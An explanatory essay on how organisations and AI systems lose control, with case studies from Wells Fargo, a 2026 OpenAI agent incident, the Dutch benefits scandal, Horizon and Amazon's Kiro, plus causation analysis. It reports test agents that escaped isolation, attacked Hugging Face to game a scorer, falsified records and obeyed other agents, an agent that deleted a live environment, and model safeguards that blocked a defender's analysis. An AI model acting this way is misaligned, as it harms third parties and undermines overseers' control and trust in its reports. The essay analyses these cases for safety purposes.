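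### Wells Fargo's false accounts

Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, wanted each household it served to hold eight of its products. Managers set sales targets for branches and their staff to reach this goal, and employees who fell short risked losing their jobs. Thousands of employees met their targets by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for, sometimes moving customers' money into them.

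In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, published Wells Fargo's own analysis, which found that employees had opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts and applied for 565,443 credit cards that customers might not have authorised. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 people for this, and it paid $185 million in penalties to the Bureau, another federal regulator and Los Angeles. A wider review in 2017 raised the estimate to as many as 3.5 million accounts. In 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle investigations by the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and admitted that the misconduct had lasted from 2002 to 2016.

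The false accounts made little money. By the Bureau's figures, the accounts and cards in the first estimate had brought in about $2.4 million in fees. If the target was meant to encourage profitable relationships with customers, employees were meeting it without building those relationships.

Williamson's single fraction doesn't show which intentions are lost. The sales target passed through every level of the bank almost intact because a number is easy to communicate, but the understanding that customers should want the accounts did not. So a hierarchy can transmit most of its leaders' intentions and still lose the one that kept employees from pursuing the others dishonestly.

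Customers clearly lost control of their accounts. Whether the bank's leaders lost control depends on which leaders and which goal one considers. The board lost control of how the bank treated customers, but some senior managers were getting the sales they had demanded. The former head of the retail bank pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination. Regaining control took years. The bank abolished the sales targets in 2016, and in 2018 the Federal Reserve barred it from growing until it improved its management, a restriction that lasted until June 2025.

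### The agents that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, lost control of AI agents it was testing for hacking ability, and the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that each agent had to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. But 198 of the 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. They found ways to leave one another messages and to get online. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

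Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to work out the hidden code for any task, but they assumed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information to help them fool the scorer. According to OpenAI, its scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

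| Who lost control | Of what | When | How they regained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keeping its agents apart and offline | On and off, 12 May to 20 July | Stopped the tests and cut off network access |
| OpenAI | Parts of its own research systems | 26 June to 5 July, and 13 to 20 July | Revoked credentials and rebuilt the systems |
| Hugging Face | Some internal servers, credentials and private data | 11 to 13 July | Closed the flaws, replaced credentials and rebuilt machines |

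OpenAI had several earlier chances to act. One of its teams noticed some of the unauthorised messages and internet use in late May, but the leaders who handled a security alarm in early July didn't know how significant this activity was. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test on 27 June, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI shut down the service that the agents had been misusing. It resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

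Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. It had found no tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, nearly a week after Hugging Face had locked the agents out, and OpenAI connected the alarm to the attack the next day. On 29 July it shut down the last version it had found of the research model and closely related models.

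The defenders also had some luck. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process ended these agents' runs. Activity had therefore already fallen sharply when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

The outside reviewers and OpenAI agreed to exclude the effectiveness of the company's safeguards from the review, and the reviewers couldn't run the main model themselves. They took no payment, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) judged that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, starting from the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. That is an extrapolation from how quickly such cheating has grown in scale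 and ambition. The agents were trying to get a pass mark, and the review found that they rarely tried to hide from people. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

Leaving aside who was to blame, this case closely resembles Wells Fargo. Agents in both cases faced targets that many couldn't meet honestly, and they worked to satisfy the measure. Both organisations failed to act on warnings in time. But 700 bank employees could not have appeared on a Saturday morning, and what the bank's employees did took them years.

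### How AI agents differ from employees

Employers rely on norms that they never write down. A manager who tells an assistant to cut the office's costs doesn't expect the assistant to sell the fire extinguishers. Older programs couldn't recognize such norms, but the July agents could. Many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether attacking it was ethical, yet Wijk and colleagues found that these concerns rarely changed what they did. Bank employees who forged applications presumably also knew they shouldn't. But an AI agent's conduct can depend on its setup far more than most employees' honesty depends on their instructions. In later tests, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get.

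The fear of punishment also works differently for an AI agent, which has no salary or liberty to lose. Developers can penalise bad conduct in training, which changes the model instead of frightening it, but a penalty that depends on detection can also teach an agent to avoid detection. The July agents expected the scorer to fail them for cheating, and many responded by trying to falsify the record, much as Downs would have predicted. Agents that had already seen a code they weren't supposed to have thought they would fail whatever they did, so, like the salesman with another job waiting, they had nothing left to lose. Other agents used this to persuade them to run risky experiments that could end their own runs.

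Speed matters because the principal has to notice a problem before she can stop it. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or nearly three a minute, day and night. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At the July rate, the agents could take about 80 more actions in that time. The company eventually wants shutdown to be automatic in severe cases, which would mean relying on another machine to control the agents.

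A developer can start a thousand copies of a model at once, whereas a firm has to find and train a thousand new employees. Copies could reduce Williamson's problem, since a director can give all of them the same instruction with no managers in between. But the copies still have to interpret the instruction, and they may build a hierarchy themselves. In July one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, some of which then delegated parts of the work. If one agent discovers something useful, hundreds of others could also be using it as a tool within hours.

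Copies are likely to make the same mistakes, which weakens an old safeguard. Banks often require two people to approve a large payment because one may catch what the other misses. If each checker misses a fraction p of bad payments, and r is the correlation between their misses, the fraction that gets past both is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Two independent checkers who each miss 10 per cent of errors will together miss 1 per cent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they will together miss 5.5 per cent, and if the correlation is 1, the second checker adds nothing. In July, more than 90 per cent of the agents active on the message board during the main phase joined the attack. People can err together too, as thousands of bank employees did under the same targets. But the outside reviewers had a version of this problem that no human auditor has, because they had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of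 the models involved, to read most of the records. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was supposed to assess.

The clearest advantage AI agents offer their principals is that they are easier to inspect. Nobody has a transcript of what a Wells Fargo employee was thinking while filling in a false application, but the reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring system, which reads such reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face, but the system hadn't been running on these tests. However, about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the examples the reviewers found were small and obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

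Finally, people can refuse an unlawful order, and soldiers have a duty to refuse one that is plainly criminal. People can also tell somebody. Wells Fargo employees talked to the *Los Angeles Times*, which reported on the pressure at the bank in 2013, nearly three years before the regulators acted. AI agents can refuse too, and a few of the July agents declined to take part. But the reviewers found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some reasoned that it wasn't their job, and others that they had no way to report what they had seen. In another case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, but then treated a second agent as its principal and ran the code because that agent had posted a message telling it to.

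This last difference could matter more than speed. A tyrant needs soldiers and clerks, and some of them may disobey. If AI agents replaced these people and obeyed every order from anyone with the right credentials, that check would disappear. Developers could train agents to refuse such orders, but somebody would have to decide which orders they should refuse, and the tyrant might be able to retrain them.

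### States and companies as earlier artificial agents

In *The Handover* (2023), the British political theorist David Runciman argues that people have already handed control to artificial persons, the modern states and corporations they built to act for them. Thomas Hobbes had called the state an artificial man in 1651. States and corporations follow rules, outlive their members, and take on debts or fight wars that no individual could. On Runciman's account, AI would be the second great transfer of decisions to things that aren't human, and its outcome depends partly on which states and corporations control it.

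The philosopher Christian List reached a related view in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He treats something as an agent if it has beliefs and goals of some kind and acts on them, and he argues that both organisations and AI systems can meet this test. A group's decisions needn't match those of its members. Suppose the three directors on a board agree that their firm should launch a ladder only if it is both safe and profitable.

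| | Is it safe? | Is it profitable? | Should we launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two reasons and follows the result, the firm launches a ladder that two of its three directors wouldn't launch, even though nobody has disobeyed or misunderstood anything. The decision comes from the firm's procedure, so replacing a bad director may not change it.

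Unlike AI systems, states and companies are made of people, who can resign, leak documents or go to prison. Wells Fargo could open a false account only if an employee was willing to do it, and investigators could question that employee afterwards. But this check can be weak. Thousands of Wells Fargo employees went along with the scheme for years, and those who objected took a risk. In 2017 the US Department of Labor ordered the bank to pay $5.4 million and reinstate a manager it had dismissed after the manager reported suspected fraud by colleagues.

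The comparison is still useful, because societies have spent centuries learning to restrain artificial agents with constitutions, audits and rules on who pays for damage. List suggests that some AI systems may need comparable arrangements so that somebody remains responsible for what they do. But many of those restraints work through the people inside the organisation. If a bank replaced its branch staff with AI agents, the courts could still pursue its board, but there would be far fewer employees who might report misconduct to a newspaper.

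### Freedom and obedience

An agent that did only what its orders literally required would be of little use. Trade unions sometimes exploit this by working to rule, where employees bring the business close to a halt by following every regulation exactly. Principals have to leave agents some freedom and decide how much.

A simple model of delegation gives a rule. Suppose the wholesaler sells 100 spades a week on average, with a standard deviation of 30, and the cost of a bad order grows with the square of the error. If the directors always order 100, their expected squared error is 30², or 900. Their AI agent can forecast demand perfectly, but its makers trained it to avoid empty shelves, so it always orders 20 too many. Its squared error is 20², or 400, so the directors do better by letting it decide. In general, delegation pays if

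bias² < uncertainty²

where bias is how far the agent's choice differs from what the principal would want if she knew the facts, and uncertainty is the standard deviation of her own guess. If demand became harder to predict and the standard deviation rose to 60, the directors would do well to accept an agent that ordered up to 60 spades too many. So the more an agent knows that its principal doesn't, the more misalignment she should tolerate. A principal may hand over one decision after another, each time for good reasons, to an agent whose goals never get any closer to hers.

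Armies have long looked for a compromise. The American Interest's *Mission Orders and Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2013) describes the US Army's mission orders, in which a commander explains what to achieve and leaves much of the method to the people on the spot. The wholesaler could similarly let its agent order what it likes up to a fixed weekly limit. This works only if the agent respects the limit. OpenAI told the July agents which flaw they had to use, and they understood this perfectly well.

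Making agents more likely to refuse also has drawbacks. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The company had to use a model on its own computers instead. A more obedient commercial model would have helped Hugging Face, but it would also help the next attacker. OpenAI is now training its agents to stop or ask for clarification when a task seems impossible. That would have helped in July, but an agent that gives up too easily will fail at difficult tasks that a more persistent one could have solved.

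## Deciding whether AI caused a loss of control

An AI system can be in use when control is lost without having caused the loss. The garden-tool wholesaler might run out of spades because its AI agent ordered too few, because the warehouse flooded, or because the directors had cut the budget for stock. To tell these causes apart, an investigator has to describe the loss, find out what the AI did, and work out what would have happened if the AI had not done it.

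A description of the loss has to name who lost control, which goal they lost control of, and the baseline for comparison, which is easy to forget. If the wholesaler ran out of spades in two of the ten springs before it had an agent, one shortage afterwards is not a sign of a loss of control, but six in the next ten springs would be.

### What the AI did

An AI system can have any of six roles in a loss, and sometimes more than one.

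| Role | Example | Sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that resists direction | An agent keeps ordering after a manager tells it to stop | It acted against an instruction it had received |
| A component that fails | A forecasting model predicts a rush for snow shovels in May | It did its own task badly |
| A source of disturbance | Machine-written stories flood a magazine | It added to what the controller had to deal with |
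| An influence on goals | A chatbot encourages a delusion | Somebody's aims changed after using it |
| A tool for taking control from others | A government uses AI to silence its critics | Somebody gained the control that others lost |
| A bystander | The warehouse floods while the agent is running | The loss didn't depend on anything the AI did |

AI's role in a loss of control depends on whose loss is being considered. Software that finds a government's critics may work perfectly for the government, but for the critics it is a tool the government uses against them. Chin and colleagues describe this as one party gaining control as another loses it, though people can also lose control without anyone gaining it. It can also be hard to tell whether an AI resisted control or failed. An agent that deletes a database may have ignored an instruction or misunderstood it, and perhaps only the agent's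 records will show which.

### Two tests

The first test is whether the loss would have happened without the AI. Lawyers call this the but-for test. If the loss would not have happened, the AI was a cause, and the loss was AI-induced.

The second test is whether the loss would have happened if human staff or ordinary software had done the same job with the same instructions and permissions. Suppose the wholesaler's directors tell the agent to spend the whole budget by Friday, and it buys 9,000 rakes. The agent was a cause, because nobody would have bought the rakes without it. But if a clerk given the same instruction would also have bought them, it made no difference that the buyer was an AI, and the fault lies in the instruction. If a clerk would have phoned the directors before buying, the loss depended on using an AI.

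Investigators have to decide whether "without the AI" means that people do the same job instead, or whatever the organisation would have done if it hadn't used the AI. The two tests are the same for an agent that orders stock, because somebody has to order it and the staff would do so without the agent. They differ when the organisation would otherwise have left the job undone. For example, a tax office might never pay enough people to assess the risk of fraud in every claim, but a program can do it cheaply.

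### When something else would have caused the loss anyway

The first test gives the wrong answer when a second cause would have produced the same outcome without the first. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's throw is also accurate, so the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, but Suzy is still clearly the one who broke it.

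The same thing could happen at the wholesaler. Its agent wrongly deletes the list of suppliers at 2 am. A clean-up program that somebody set up badly years ago runs at 3 am and would have deleted the list if the agent hadn't. The list would have been gone by morning either way, so the agent fails the first test even though it deleted the list.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, two American computer scientists, developed a definition of causation that handles such cases. In Halpern's 2015 version, A is a cause of B if three conditions hold:

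1. A and B both happened.
2. If A had been different, and some chosen set of other facts had stayed as they actually were, B would not have happened.
3. A contains nothing superfluous. (Dropping a lit cigarette may cause a fire, but dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing doesn't count as the cause.)

The second condition improves on the but-for test. The clean-up program deleted nothing that night. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose the agent had left the list alone, the list would have survived, so the agent was a cause. No choice of facts to hold fixed makes the clean-up program a cause. If we hold no facts fixed, the condition is the same as the but-for test, so anything that passes that test also counts as a cause here.

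Two causes may also act together when either would have been enough. Halpern's example is a dry forest that burns down after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. Under his 2015 definition, the lightning and the match together are the cause and each is part of it, whereas under the earlier versions each was a cause by itself. If a dock strike and a bad order by the agent would each have emptied the wholesaler's shelves, the agent is at least part of the cause, although it would not count as a cause under the first test.

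A similar problem arises when many small contributions produce an outcome together. If a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, no single voter made the difference. But if any eight of the 17 had voted for the other candidate, that candidate would have won 10 to 9. Any eight of them together are therefore a cause of the result, and each of the 17 is part of such a cause. The same reasoning applies to the machine-written stories that led *Clarkesworld* to close submissions. The magazine would still have closed them if any one story had not been sent, but probably not if several hundred had not been.

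A weakness of this approach is that the answer depends on which facts the investigator includes. Halpern shows that adding a variable for *how* the forest burned can turn the lightning from part of a cause into a cause. He also writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) compares twelve formal definitions, one of which is equivalent to his. So the definition won't settle a dispute between people who disagree about what happened, but it does prevent a firm from clearing its AI merely by pointing to something else that would have gone wrong an hour later.

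### The probability that AI was the cause

Often nobody can reconstruct what would have happened in a particular case, and investigators have only failure rates. Suppose that 5 per cent of shops that use an AI agent to order stock run out of spades in spring, compared with 2 per cent of shops where staff do the ordering. One of the shops with an agent has run out. If p₁ is the failure rate with AI and p₀ is the rate without it, the probability that the shop would have been fine without the agent is

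(p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁ = (0.05 − 0.02) ÷ 0.05 = 0.6

Of every 100 shops with an agent, five run out. Two of them would have run out anyway, so three of the five ran out because of the agent.

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows that this calculation needs two assumptions. One is that there is no confounding, meaning that the two groups of shops would have done equally well under the same arrangements. If shops bought agents because their demand was hard to predict, 4 per cent of them might have run out of stock even with staff doing the ordering. The probability would then be only (5 − 4) ÷ 5, or 20 per cent.

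The other assumption is that the agent never prevents a shortage that staff would have let happen. Without it, the probability could be anywhere from 60 to 100 per cent. For instance, the agent might have prevented shortages at both of the shops that would have run out under human staff, and caused shortages at five others. All five shortages would then be due to the agent, and the probability would be 100 per cent.

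American courts have often held a defendant responsible if exposure to something more than doubled the risk of harm. Here the risk is two and a half times as high. Tian and Pearl show that if there is no confounding, a doubled risk means the probability that the exposure caused the harm is at least 50 per cent, so the rule is a cautious version of "more probable than not".

Both calculations assume that each shop's outcome under either arrangement is already fixed. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, consider outcomes that depend partly on pure chance. If nothing hidden affects the result, removing the agent would mean a new random draw, with a 98 per cent chance that the shop avoided a shortage. The probability of causation is therefore 1 − p₀, or 0.98.

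This formula no longer includes the AI's failure rate. An agent that failed in only 1 per cent of shops, half as often as staff, would still have a 98 per cent chance of having caused each shortage. So an AI can be the likely cause of a particular loss even if it makes such losses rarer overall. For spades, the range of 60 to 100 per cent seems better, because hidden factors such as a warm March affect every shop, whoever does the ordering.

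Real figures are hard to use in the formula. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, reports that the code-review company CodeRabbit found 1.7 times as many problems in AI-written code as in human code. The security company Apiiro found that developers who used AI introduced about ten times as many security problems. If these ratios were relative risks, the formula would give 41 per cent and 90 per cent. But both studies counted problems, not failures of running systems, and developers who use AI may introduce more problems simply because they write more code.

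### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded thousands of euros back. When the demands arrived, the parents lost control of their household finances. Chin and colleagues cite the scandal as an example of a misaligned AI system because the authority used software to pick out risky claims from 2013 to 2019.

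Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes this software as a risk classification model that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that dual nationality counted as a risk factor. The model was a component that failed at finding fraud.

But a high score didn't by itself take money from a family. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, blames the law, the officials and the courts. The law was inflexible and had no hardship clause. Under an "all or nothing" approach, a small error could cost parents the whole benefit. Officials pursued entire groups of parents, knowing that some were probably law-abiding. Parents whom they judged to have acted with malice or gross negligence could not repay in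 instalments. Until October 2019 the administrative courts upheld an approach even harsher than the law required.

Risk profiles that used nationality were outside the inquiry's remit, so the fact that it barely mentioned them isn't evidence that the model was harmless. Its chronology is more useful, because it shows that members of parliament were already debating the treatment of parents at one childminding agency, De Appelbloesem, in 2010 and 2011, before the period to which Chin and colleagues date the software.

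The first test therefore gives different answers for different parents. Officials who pursued every parent at a particular agency didn't need a model to score them one by one, so the model probably wasn't a cause of what happened to those parents. Other parents may have come under suspicion only because the model gave them a high score. For any such parents, both the model and the law were causes, since neither alone would have ruined them.

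On the second test, officials told to treat a second nationality as suspicious would have picked many of the same people without the model. They might have got through fewer applications, so the model could have increased the number of victims. The 2020 inquiry didn't count how many parents the model had selected, so nobody can say how much of the scandal AI caused. Calling the whole scandal a failure of AI explains why some families came under suspicion, but it doesn't explain why suspicion was so ruinous.

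### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office scandal resembles the Dutch one, but it involved no AI. Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, falsely showed money missing from local branches, and the Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran them liable. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that about 1,000 people were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015, and that about 10,000 were eligible for compensation when the first volume of the public inquiry's final report came out in 2025. Some had to repay small sums and others went to prison, according to the inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025).

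Horizon is a useful comparison for the second test because ordinary software helped cause the subpostmasters to lose control of their businesses and, in some cases, their liberty. If a machine-learning system had produced the same false shortfalls, the Post Office could have prosecuted the same people on the same evidence, and newspapers would probably be calling it an AI scandal. Horizon was an accounting program from the 1990s, but it already had many features that people associate with AI, such as being opaque and impossible for its users to challenge.

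The software was also only part of the cause. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't, and subpostmasters seldom could. The inquiry concluded that some senior people at the Post Office knew the original version of Horizon could make errors. A new version replaced it in 2010, but some employees knew this one had bugs too, and the wrongful convictions continued for another five years.

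### Amazon and Kiro

Part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, failed in December 2025 after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to it. Four people familiar with the events told the Financial Times that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*).

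Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the failure affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It told the newspaper that Kiro normally requests authorisation before acting, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Employees told the newspaper that the engineer hadn't needed a second person's approval, which would usually be required.

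AWS lost control of a modest operational goal, keeping its cost-tracking service running in one region. Chin and colleagues describe a much larger outage, of every service that relied on the affected system, and cite it as a case of an AI resetting some of AWS's goals. Neither Amazon's account nor the newspaper's supports this. AWS presumably wanted the service to keep running throughout.

On the first test, Kiro was a cause. According to the newspaper, it chose the deletion, and Amazon didn't deny this in its statement. The permissions were a cause too, because with narrower ones Kiro could not have carried out its plan. Amazon's defence is that the involvement of AI was a coincidence and that a person could have made the same mistake. This concerns the second test, but that test is whether a person *would* have made the mistake. Gizmodo makes much the same objection, that a person could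 have done it but didn't.

An engineer asked to fix a running service would probably not start by deleting it, but engineers do make such mistakes. Settling the matter would require knowing how often people and agents with the same permissions make them. Amazon, which sells Kiro and so has a reason to prefer user error as the explanation, told the newspaper that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It published no rates, so the second test remains unresolved.

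A later dispute is easier to judge. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. It also reported that internal documents at first mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon says that only one incident involved an AI tool, and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an out-of-date internal wiki.

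If the engineer would not have made the mistake without the AI's advice, the AI was a cause, whatever Amazon calls it. So this incident passes the first test for being AI-induced. But a colleague who had read the same wiki might well have given the same advice, so it probably didn't matter that the adviser was an AI.

### Cause and responsibility

Some writers object to blaming AI agents for anything. Homeland Security News Wire's *The 'War Games' Problem*, an article by a scholar of technology law and ethics, argues that only humans can go rogue. On this view, headlines about rogue agents wrongly suggest that AI companies could have done little to stop them. Computer scientists have known for decades that software pursuing a fixed objective will try every option that nobody has ruled out, so companies that didn't specify the limits are responsible for the failure.

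The warning about headlines is fair, because a company benefits if the public thinks of its product as a runaway animal. But the argument doesn't fit every case, since OpenAI had set limits for the agents that broke into Hugging Face and failed to enforce them.

The argument also conflates causation with responsibility. A cause is something that made a difference to the outcome, while responsibility depends on what people knew, what they could have prevented and what their duties were. Suppose a forest burns only if lightning strikes and an arsonist also lights a match. If both happen, both are causes of the fire, but only the arsonist is to blame. An AI agent can be a cause in the way lightning is, but the people who built it or chose to switch it on may be responsible for the outcome.

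Calling an agent a cause therefore doesn't excuse the people involved. Without Horizon's errors, there would have been no false shortfalls to prosecute anyone over, but the police are still investigating people. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that the police have 53 people of interest, have interviewed 13 under caution, and hope to send files to prosecutors by early 2028.

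Even when a company is responsible for a loss of control, its AI still needs attention. Similarly, a dog owner who leaves the gate open is liable if the dog bites a postman, but should still find out whether the dog is more likely to bite than others.

### Correcting the AI or repairing the institution

The choice between correcting the AI and repairing the institution depends mainly on the second test. If staff or ordinary software would have caused the same loss, replacing the AI will achieve little. Amazon's out-of-date wiki, for example, would still mislead engineers who read it themselves. If the loss depended on something particular to the AI, such as a tendency to delete what it was asked to fix, then its developers need to retrain, restrict or withdraw it.

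Even then, repairing the institution may prevent more losses than removing the AI. Suppose 1,000 shops use the ordering agent and 50 run out of spades. Going back to human staff would cut this to 20. Keeping the agent and adding a check that catches 80 per cent of bad orders, whoever places them, would cut it to 10. Stopping the agent would be safer if it resists direction, because it may learn to get its orders past the check, which would then prevent few losses.

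Stopping an AI may also be sensible before anyone knows what is causing a loss of control, if the organisation can manage without the AI. Afterwards, more than one repair may be necessary. If the Dutch authorities had only switched off their model, parents accused by other means would still have had to repay everything. Adding only a hardship clause would have saved many families from ruin, but the model would still have flagged people for investigation because of their nationality.

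After the Kiro failure, Amazon made review by a colleague mandatory for access to live systems. This institutional fix should help whether the next bad change comes from a person or an agent, but people can let such checks lapse. Nolan describes Alexey Grigorev, an engineer whose mistake in setting up a new laptop led Anthropic's Claude Code to delete a live database with years of course records. He recovered the data, and admitted that he had removed the safety checks himself by letting the agent both plan and carry out the changes. Claude Code can be set to ask for permission, but some programmers let it act without asking to save time. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they had stopped reviewing the code at all.

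## Whether humanity has control to lose

When the garden-tool wholesaler runs out of spades, an investigator can ask its directors what they were trying to do, but humanity has no directors to ask. Chin and colleagues note that the species has no defined seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no deliberately designed control loop. They still think humanity can be in control, in the sense that people can collectively set and revise the goals that determine their future. The United Nations does some of this on humanity's behalf, for instance with its Sustainable Development Goals. But control also requires achieving goals, so the claim needs support from at least one case in which people around the world noticed a problem, agreed what to do and changed the outcome.

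### The ozone layer

The best example of human control is the protection of the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in fridges and spray cans, could destroy it. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and in September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited production of the gases. The protocol is one of the few treaties that every country has ratified, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026) gives the organisation's estimate that countries have phased out 99 per cent of the substances that damage ozone.

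The gases last for decades, so recovery is slow. Since about 2000, their level over Antarctica has fallen roughly a third of the way back to what it was before the hole appeared. A 2022 scientific assessment expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if policies stayed the same.

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to whether the Montreal Protocol is working. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, while the 2026 hole grew to 10.5 million square miles because the winds that circle the pole were unusually strong. It would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting gases had still been at their peak. People kept control of their emissions of these gases, even though winds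 they could not affect enlarged the hole that year.

They have also fixed problems with the treaty several times. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising. They traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions later fell. Governments have also extended the treaty to replacement gases that don't damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate. By September 2025, according to the WMO, 164 parties had ratified that amendment, which should avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100. The next problems may be harder to fix. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that space debris and emissions from chemicals used as raw materials could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

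Few global problems are as easy to solve as ozone depletion. A small number of companies made the gases responsible and could develop substitutes, the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and everyone wanted to avoid more skin cancer. In 1997 governments adopted a similar kind of treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, to limit greenhouse gases, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since grown by more than half. Humanity has therefore been able to control ozone depletion but, so far, not greenhouse gas emissions, much as most people and firms achieve some of their goals and not others.

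The ozone case also generalises less well to problems that grow quickly. Governments took 13 years to agree on a treaty after the first warning. The rule of thumb for unstable systems allows a delay that long only if the problem takes at least 18 years to double. A problem that doubled every year would need a response within about nine months.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

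1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI can replace that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
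5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can spread to the rest.
6. If they all drift the same way, people may become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. A supermarket stocks bread because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that workers receive about 60 per cent of American national income and that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Every modern economy so far has needed people, so it is easy to overlook how much they benefit from being needed.

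Firms that insist on human decisions may lose business to firms that don't. Expecting AI can have a similar effect. If a student expects AI to do the accounts by the time she qualifies, she will study something else, and employers will then have fewer accountants to hire and more reason to buy the AI. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of conversations with Claude, adds an intermediate stage in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams do better work but the people in them let the assistant's judgement replace their own, important work could stop reflecting human values while people are still doing it.

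States need people as taxpayers, and as soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives off AI profits to a rentier state, which lives off oil or similar income and so depends less on its citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. A 2011 study by the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, which followed countries over many decades, found that growing dependence on oil and minerals didn't generally make them more authoritarian. So a government that stops needing its citizens' taxes may still answer to them if its institutions are strong enough. But oil states have always needed human soldiers and officials, so their history can't show what happens when a government needs neither.

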